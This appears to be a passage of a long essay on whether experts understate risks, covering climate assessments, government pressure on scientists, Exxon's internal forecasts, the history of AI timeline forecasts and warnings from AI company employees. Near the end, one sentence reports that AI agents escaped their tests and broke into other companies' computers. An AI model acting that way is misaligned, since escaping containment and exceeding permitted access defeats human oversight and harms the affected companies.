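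Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues studied this decision and others like it for their book *Discerning Experts*. Their summary in Scientific American, *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, reports a tendency to underestimate threats in assessments of acid rain, the ozone hole and the ice. They found no fraud or deliberate deception, and no reason to doubt that assessments broadly reflect what experts think.

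They attribute it partly to a desire to speak with one voice. Suppose most scientists think the answer to a question lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can agree on 1 to 10, so the group reports that range. If nine scientists expect 5 and a tenth expects 100, the average is 14.5, which is above the top of the reported range. This can happen even if nobody is afraid or holds an unusual standard of proof. The direction of the error depends on how the estimates are distributed. If the outliers had been more hopeful than the rest, the same process would have made the report too gloomy.

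Many of the scientists also believed that overestimating a threat would damage their credibility, while underestimating it would do them little harm. They called low estimates "conservative", but a town that relies on an underestimate could build its sea wall too low. The book also reports that university life rewards people who disagree with prominent colleagues. Scientists may therefore be bolder in their own papers than in the joint reports that governments read.

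The authors recommend that assessments stop treating agreement as a goal and explain disagreements openly. The IPCC has moved some way in this direction. In its 2021 report, it said it could not rule out a sea-level rise of nearly 2 m by 2100 if emissions were very high.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

Scientists have forecast temperature much better than sea level. The best-known test gives each forecast a skill score, which is roughly

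1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of a forecast of no warming)

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, gives 18 academic and government forecasts published between 1970 and 2007 an average score of 69% for accuracy. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast of 0.25 °C of warming per decade scores 75% if the world warms by 0.20 °C. Hansen's 1988 forecasts scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the scenario.

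The scientist who complained most about understatement had overestimated the warming. More recently, several of the models that research groups prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report projected too much warming, and the report used other evidence to lower its forecasts. Many studies of the effects of climate change have also relied on a scenario in which the world's coal use grows several-fold by 2100. Some called this scenario "business as usual", which made severe outcomes look more likely than they were. If scientists were generally reluctant to alarm people, they should have avoided that mistake.

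The debate about temperature reopened in 2025, after two years of record heat, when Hansen and colleagues argued that warming had accelerated and that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by about 4.5 °C. The IPCC considers 2.5 to 4 °C likely. If Hansen is right, temperature forecasts have been too mild as well, and his 1988 model was closer to the truth than its score suggests.

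### When governments do the silencing

Norms of restraint are hard to distinguish from honest uncertainty, but an official who forbids a scientist to give an interview is plainly engaged in suppression. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit, produced the first large survey of such interference in climate science, *Atmosphere of Pressure*, with a whistleblowers' group in 2007, during the presidency of George W. Bush. The survey was mailed to more than 1,600 climate scientists at seven US federal agencies, and 279 replied. Of those who answered the question, 46% had seen or experienced pressure to remove phrases such as "global warming" from documents, and 43% had seen or experienced edits that changed the meaning of findings. About 58% had personally experienced at least one incident of interference in five years, compared with 22% at a research centre outside the government.

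Critics said the survey was too small, and a senator replied at a hearing that one case of tampering was too many (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-1060*). The survey's low response rate is a bigger problem, because scientists with a grievance had more reason to reply. But 150 people reported an incident, so at least 9% of those who received the questionnaire had experienced one. The comparison with the outside centre is weaker, since only 29 of its scientists replied.

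The investigators also found that one agency had repeatedly stopped a scientist from telling journalists about a possible link between hurricanes and global warming. Officials sent the journalists to another scientist, whose views were closer to government policy. The second scientist may have been sincere, but the public still heard a misleading sample of expert opinion because officials had chosen who would speak.

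In Canada, Stephen Harper's government required scientists at the environment ministry to get approval before speaking to the media. The scientists' union, PIPSC, commissioned a survey, *The Big Chill* (2013), which 4,069 of 15,398 federal scientists in all fields completed. About 90% said they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 86% did not think that, if they knew of a decision that might harm the public, they could reveal it without fear of retaliation. The 90% figure probably overstates the problem, because the question was about speaking "without constraints" and 61% of the scientists favoured some restrictions. Their reports of direct interference are stronger evidence. In the survey, 37% said that managers or press officers had stopped them from answering a question within the past five years, and 24% said they had at least sometimes been asked to leave out or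 alter information for non-scientific reasons.

The government responded by pointing to its support for university research, Global News reported. In a 2015 letter quoted in PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*, the next prime minister, Justin Trudeau, told his science minister to ensure that government scientists could speak freely. Such an instruction can lift official restrictions, but it cannot remove restraint that has become habitual among scientists.

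A change of government does not always end the pressure. Under President Joe Biden, 26% of US federal scientists told the Union of Concerned Scientists that they had been told to omit politically contentious words, compared with 23% in 2018 under Donald Trump (Government Executive, 2023). However, the organisation found that interference had fallen overall.

### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Since Trump returned to office in 2025, the US government has gone beyond editing documents. Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts* reports that agencies ordered scientists to stop much of their climate research. At least two agencies suspended staff who had spoken out, some of whom later lost their jobs. The administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's spending on global change research by 97%, according to The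 New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back*.

In April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the board that sets the foundation's policies, according to the Silencing Science Tracker, a public record of such actions. In May the White House budget office proposed that political appointees check whether each discretionary grant advances the president's priorities. If the rule takes effect, it will tie research money to political approval more directly than anything Hansen described.

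Researchers seem to be adapting. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* describes a survey of US university scientists in all fields. Over half said they had reviewed or changed keywords in their grant proposals for fear of the consequences for their work or careers. Some 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said publicly, and more than a third had abandoned research plans. The share who changed keywords is close to the one Kempner found among health researchers whose own grants had been attacked.

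Not all of the government's efforts have succeeded. It shut down climate.gov, its main website explaining climate science, but a non-profit restored the contents in June 2026 (Geigner, 2026, *NFP Restores All The Content From Climate.gov That Trump Attempted To Disappear*). Some of the scientists it dismissed from writing the national climate report are continuing the work independently, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). These efforts can't recover the results of studies that nobody carried out.

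Political interference does little to explain the IPCC's low forecasts of sea level rise. The IPCC's authors come from many countries, and Brysse and colleagues note that the pattern began before the worst attacks on climate scientists. Brysse and colleagues think outside pressure mattered mainly because it pushed in the same direction as scientists' own instincts.

### What Exxon knew and what it said

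The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, provides unusually good evidence of a private–public gap because journalists and researchers have obtained its internal documents. Supran and colleagues found 16 temperature forecasts in seven internal memos and five published papers that the company's scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003.

The company's forecasts predicted an average of 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C for independent scientists, and had an average skill score of 67%. Between 63% and 83% of the company's forecasts matched the warming that later occurred, depending on how Supran and colleagues counted. On the strictest count, ten of the 16 matched, four predicted too little warming and two predicted too much. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around the year 2000, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that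 it had detected a human influence.

Exxon's public statements were very different. A 1988 memo set out a policy of emphasising "the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were too poor to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. The company's own 1982 forecast implied a difference of 1.3 °C.

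The company's scientists had also reported uncertainty, of about 21% in either direction, compared with 16% for independent scientists. But their range excluded zero warming, and none of them suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

Exxon's defence, as Scientific American reported, is that its understanding developed along with everyone else's and that it made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public. This is a fair answer to the charge that it hid a discovery, since any climate scientist could have read those papers, but it does not explain why its executives told the public something else. The forecasts came from Exxon's scientists and the public statements from its executives, so the contradiction does not show that Raymond or Tillerson privately believed the forecasts. They may have distrusted their own scientists, though they had an obvious financial reason to do so.

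Two of the three authors have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so they have a stake in the argument, but other researchers can check their figures against the documents. Exxon won a 2019 case in New York over whether it had misled investors about climate change. Dozens of cities, counties and states have since sued it and other oil companies over what they told the public.

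## AI timelines: promises, funding cuts and caution since 1956

The founders of AI expected human-level machines decades too early, while most forecasters in recent years have expected progress to come later than it did. If money shaped these forecasts, the early ones should look like sales pitches, and the later ones should be cautious because the field had lost funding for promising too much.

### What the founders promised

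The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The field's leaders were soon giving dates:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to take over every human function in organisations | Well before 1985 |
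| 1963 | John McCarthy | A thinking machine | About 1973 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, includes the predictions from 1958, 1967 and 1970, though Minsky maintained that he had been misquoted in the 1970 one. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but not until 1997.

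McCarthy was clearly thinking about funding when he made his forecast. In *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite*, the New York Times reporter John Markoff traces the forecast to a proposal McCarthy sent to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the whole field had nothing to sell, so it depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near.

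But ARPA funded well-connected laboratories without competitive review and without asking for specific results, so AI's founders may not have needed to predict dates to get money. Simon's 1960 forecast would also have been an odd way to seek funding, because he expected that as machines replaced professionals, more people would work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (mahouts drive elephants) and fewer as scientists and executives.

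Haigh also notes that researchers in computer graphics and databases made overly optimistic forecasts in the same years, but eventually surpassed them. The military paid for much of that work too, so military funding cannot explain why only AI's forecasts failed so badly. AI's problems turned out to be harder, often because the number of possibilities a computer had to search grew explosively with the size of the problem. AI's founders seem to have sincerely misjudged this difficulty. Funding better explains why they were so confident in public, and why colleagues who shared the money had little reason to correct them.

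### The cuts

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 ALPAC, a panel sponsored by the Pentagon, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on the field, and American funding ended. A historian quoted in Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* says research came "to a virtual end" for over a decade.

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported to the UK's Science Research Council that no part of AI had achieved the impact its researchers had promised. The government then stopped supporting AI at most British universities. According to Haigh, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh, which suggests that the cuts were not simply a punishment for hype. In the same year the US Congress, worried about military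 influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding research without direct military relevance, which hurt AI regardless of whether anyone had exaggerated.

The cuts also did less widespread damage than AI researchers remember. Membership of the main American AI society grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Haigh suggests that the cuts fell mostly on a few elite laboratories, whose researchers were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. These researchers may have taught younger colleagues to fear a collapse that most of the field never experienced.

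The collapse of the late 1980s was much broader. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of rules. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh recounts how Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the approach, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested massively in it. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies in the field. The government money came, so this is a clear case of a warning that brought in funding, although he was warning about a foreign rival rather than the technology.

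At least one insider objected while AI was still attracting funding. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" about excessive expectations. In his worst case, AI companies would fail, nobody would fund anything connected with AI, and everybody would hurriedly rename their projects. Much of this was happening within five years. The Pentagon abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and start-ups closed as their sales slumped.

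### Avoiding the name

Several people have described the renaming that McDermott predicted. Markoff reported in *Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2005), another New York Times article, that some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like dreamers. According to a University of Washington history quoted in Popular Science, AI programmes were disguised under names such as "informatics" and "machine learning" to keep their funding. Ora Lassila, who helped launch a project in the early 2000s to make the web machine-readable, suggested in 2024 that its researchers had talked about "software agents" because AI had a bad name. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) repeats his suggestion and adds that in the early 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and others avoided the term "neural networks", which was controversial among AI researchers.

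The available counts only partly support these recollections. By 2010, books mentioned "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at their 1980s peak, and attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999. News coverage began to fall in 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). However, all three would also have fallen if people had simply lost interest.

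There is some evidence that AI work continued without the AI label. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how companies in the 1990s sold the ideas behind expert systems as "business logic". A neural network conference that began in 1987 had grown much larger than the main American AI conference by the 2010s. When the chair of the leading European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help select its papers in 2011, few were interested.

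Haigh agrees that the label carried a stigma, but says these specialists also had another reason to stay away. The AI establishment had dismissed neural networks and dropped them from its textbooks, so their supporters felt more comfortable elsewhere. The term "machine learning" was also more than a euphemism, because some researchers had identified with it since the 1950s. It seems safe to say that many people avoided the AI label and that fear for their funding was one reason, but nobody knows how often it was the main one.

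A researcher can also drop the label "AI" without hiding a belief about when human-level AI will arrive. The best evidence on whether researchers hid such beliefs is a 1991 remark by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." People may have stopped talking about it because they had stopped believing in it. McCarthy, who had once promised a thinking machine in a decade, gave no date in 1978 when he wrote that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects".

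### The 2009 panel

In 2008 the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to study AI's long-term future. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, and its chairs published an interim report that August.

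Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, and about large-scale loss of control. The panellists still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

The panel openly aimed to reassure the public. Its members suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. However, the interim report gives neither a probability for these outcomes nor an argument that they are unlikely. If the experts had not yet properly defined an intelligence explosion, they had only weak grounds for telling outsiders that it was improbable.

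In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, panel co-chair Bart Selman says the 2009 Asilomar meeting was modelled on the 1975 one. The interim report claims the same spirit of social responsibility, but says the chairs chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". The alarm in 2009 came from outside the field, whereas the scientists in 1975 had raised it themselves and paused their experiments. The chairs wrote that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

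The panellists had a professional reason to be calm, since their field had only recently recovered from the last round of inflated expectations. But they issued one warning against their field's interest. They said criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make more capable computer viruses, and urged researchers to prepare before there was any evidence of such attempts. They would probably have left that out if they had only wanted to protect AI's image.

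Later events also suggest that their doubts were sincere. Selman recalls that in 2009 the outside warnings felt "too alarmist", but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributes the change mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. He also cites unprecedented commercial interest from companies such as Google and Facebook, which would have made bold timelines more respectable as well as more plausible.

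### Old predictions and moving medians

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s, to test whether such forecasts show any skill. Over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range suits anyone seeking funding, because it is close enough to interest a sponsor and far enough away that the forecaster will probably have moved on by the deadline. But Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between experts and non-experts, and most non-experts had no laboratory to fund. They also relied on published predictions, which over-represent people who expect AI soon.

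Surveys avoid that problem by asking everyone. AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier.

Researchers who answer anonymously have little reason to fear ridicule, so such a sudden change probably came more from surprise than from new courage. Part of it could also come from the sample, since the 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that the dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

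The wording of the question matters even more. Other respondents in 2023 estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined answers did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations suggests that many researchers had no firm timeline to state or conceal.

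Experts did better at forecasting specific, near-term achievements. Asterisk's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what happened and judges the experts "just right" overall.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

That verdict did not hold for long. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had been too slow, and that the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, had been slower still. These are some of his examples:

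| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by the hours a human expert would need | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
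| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The median researcher's forecast for the mathematical problem was less than two years old and was wrong by 28 years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that when a panel of experts was polled on a similar question in 2025, the most optimistic quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave it 30%.

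Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, and they were only slightly off. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also slightly too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

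Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so his conclusion suits him, though he also reports his own misses. Other scorekeepers judge the executives more harshly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably the least accurate, and gives no credit for predictions that come true a few months late.

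How accurate forecasts look also depends on what is measured. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly close, and that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete are 33 times the length of the tasks it reliably completes inside OpenAI. The experts' caution therefore looks much more mistaken about mathematics than about everyday work, and Todd himself notes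 that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment so far.

### Incentives or poor extrapolation

When the executives were wrong, they predicted advances too early, as one would expect from people who need investors. But they were also among the most accurate groups, despite having the strongest incentive to exaggerate. Anyone who dismissed them as salesmen would have made worse forecasts than someone who believed them and allowed for some delay.

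The experts' errors could come from fear of ridicule, which people still face for proposing bold timelines. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Yet the 2054 forecast came from a survey, where nobody could mock an individual's answer. Superforecasters had no careers in AI to protect, and they predicted slower progress than the experts did. Both groups may have made the mistakes Todd admits to. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate how scores grow when they start low. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect another two-point rise, but if the score keeps doubling, it will go from 10% to 20% as quickly as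 it went from 2% to 4%.

Past disappointments can lead experts to make the same error even when they aren't afraid. A driverless car from Stanford won a 131-mile desert race in 2005. In *Behind Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec said that many informed observers had expected such problems to remain unsolved for decades. He attributed their pessimism to decades of disappointing experiments.

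The comparison with superforecasters does not rule out that career incentives affected experts' forecasts. Experts should have been more accurate because they know more about AI, and their lead might have been larger without professional caution. By spring 2026 they had lost that lead on at least one question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts may have been slower to give up their habit of caution, or they may have known of obstacles that the superforecasters had missed.

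## Warnings from inside AI companies: contracts, dismissals and resignations

Employees of AI companies are often the first people who could warn about a new system, because they may work with it for months before the company announces it. But their employers approve what they publish, pay them partly in shares and can dismiss them.

### What an employee can lose

According to AIWI, the non-profit surveying AI company staff, insiders told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. They spoke anonymously because confidentiality terms generally forbid employees from revealing such information. A non-disparagement clause can also forbid employees from calling the company reckless, even if they rely only on published news reports. Neither term normally stops employees from saying that AI in general might be dangerous, but outsiders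 cannot check so broad a warning, whereas they could check the specific facts and criticisms that these terms forbid.

AI researchers receive much of their pay as equity that vests, or becomes theirs, in instalments. A researcher who leaves one year into a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $3 million. She loses that amount whether or not she criticises the company, so unvested equity mainly discourages people from resigning or risking dismissal. Vested equity can keep her quiet even after she leaves, because shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation and a scandal would lower their value.

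AI companies review their researchers' papers before publication. They have a legitimate reason to remove trade secrets, but a manager can use the same procedure to block an embarrassing result. An employee who resigns in protest loses access to the unreleased models and internal discussions that made her opinion valuable.

An engineer deciding whether to speak may also fear being blacklisted, since only a few companies train the most advanced models. Employers seldom tell applicants why they rejected them, so a blacklist would be hard to prove. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he remains unemployed. His unemployment may have other causes, but his case would still discourage an engineer from speaking.

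### Google's ethics researchers and Geoffrey Hinton

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team studying AI ethics. They and several colleagues wrote a paper criticising large language models, which Google was using in its search engine. Fortune (2021) reports that a senior manager, Megan Kacholia, met Gebru that November and demanded that she retract the paper. Gebru set conditions, including being told who had objected to it, and said that if Google didn't meet them she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

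Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and had arrived too late for a proper review. AIWI says Gebru's manager had approved the paper. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute brought it many more readers, so if Google wanted to keep the criticism quiet, it failed. About 7,000 people signed a letter supporting Gebru, and members of Congress asked Google for an explanation. But other Google researchers had now seen that writing a critical paper could harm their careers. Samy Bengio, a manager who had overseen the ethics team, resigned that April and did not mention the dispute in his farewell email.

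Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 on much better terms. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He also said the company had acted very responsibly. Dean thanked him and said that Google remained committed to a responsible approach.

Hinton was 75 and famous and had no quarrel with his employer, so he risked less by speaking out than almost anyone else in the field. He still felt that his job limited what he could say. But he had also come to think that AI more intelligent than people might arrive much sooner than the 30 to 50 years or more he had expected until shortly before he left. His earlier calm was therefore at least partly sincere, and nobody can say how much earlier he would have spoken out if he had worked elsewhere.

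### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported how OpenAI discouraged former employees from criticising it. The company paid staff partly in units that gave them a share of its profits. When employees left, it asked them to sign a general release, a promise not to sue. The release also contained a non-disparagement clause with no time limit and forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed.

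Most companies offer extra money for such a promise, but OpenAI threatened to take away what departing employees had already earned. Under its documents, they had 60 days to sign, and the company could cancel the vested units of anyone who refused. Even those who signed could not be sure of turning their units into cash, because OpenAI controlled the occasional sales and the documents let it exclude them.

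Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. AIWI estimates that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. He mentioned his refusal on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, which helped bring the agreements to light.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that contained such provisions and bore his signature. The signature shows that he had approved formal documents containing the threat, though it does not prove that he had read every clause.

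Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already agreed to it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. AIWI cites a LessWrong post estimating that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI may have released hundreds of others who never said so publicly.

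The ban on revealing the agreement probably misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. Anyone who didn't know about the agreement could reasonably have concluded that former OpenAI staff rarely complained because they had little to complain about. Current employees could have concluded the same, which is how pluralistic ignorance starts.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have strong financial reasons not to share it, and that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

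The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism over risks or punish it by taking away vested equity. They would let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. Finally, they would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after every other channel had failed.

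Companies had most reason to resist the fourth principle, because it would let employees decide for themselves that the other channels had failed. A mistaken employee could publish details that helped competitors or criminals. The signatories partly anticipated this objection by asking for an adequate anonymous process first, and said people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline.

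Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, and the five who gave their names had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that OpenAI staff thought signing openly was risky, even though Altman had apologised for the exit agreements about two weeks earlier.

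### Resignations in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team studying safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that the world was "in peril", and not only from AI. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no example from the company. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and argued in the *New York Times* that the company would be tempted to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. OpenAI said that advertisements did not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it kept users' conversations private from advertisers.

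Hitzig's warning was more useful to outsiders than Sharma's because it concerned a public decision and a specific danger. Sharma may have had reasons he could not disclose, or he may have had none beyond those in his letter.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months before he left trying to change Google's decision about a contract with the Pentagon. His essay for Transformer describes a campaign inside Google against the contract, which he says contained no restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, his longer account published in July 2026, describes lunch with Jeff Dean, a message to the chief executive, and a set of proposed limits that he says nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in, but it signed the contract in late April, after more than 600 employees had petitioned against it. Demis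 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that its AI principles had not changed.

Turner was also disappointed by prominent researchers who, he says, chose to stay silent. He anticipates the objection that they were saving their political capital for a more important fight. That might be a good reason, but it is also an easy excuse, because someone can always expect a more important fight later.

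### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that staff at OpenAI, where he had also worked, had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, he said, but were racing because they trusted nobody else to build the technology safely. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Neither company commented immediately, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

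Two senior Anthropic researchers then agreed with him publicly while still employed there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He added that among AI developers' staff, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

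This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies simply suppress warnings. Hubinger warned about the dangers of AI in general and also said that his own employer lacked a plan. If Marks is right about seniority, some worried people have stayed and been promoted, although his remark is only one person's impression.

However, Anthropic is an unusually easy place to say such things, because its founders have said many of them too. Hubinger and Marks also spoke after Coxon had drawn most of the attention, and after more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed the July letter calling for tools to slow down development. They may have found it easier to speak because others already had, as Granovetter's model predicts. But the same pattern could arise without any fear, because everyone had just learned that AI agents had escaped from their tests and broken into other companies' computers.

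Warnings from company leaders brought a different risk, a lawsuit against the companies themselves. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

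Executives can independently reach the same opinion, so their statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement. But a lawyer might advise a chief executive not to make any call for a slowdown, even a sincere one, while such a case is in court. The lawsuit could therefore discourage warnings from leaders more than from their staff, who cannot commit a company to anything.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

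OpenAI employees also spoke openly that September. Mikita Balesni wrote on X that he worked there and thought AI was "[more than] 10% likely to kill all humans". His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A third employee, Jasmine Wang, warned about the dangers of racing towards recursive self-improvement. The dismissal of all three became public on 1 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes their posts.

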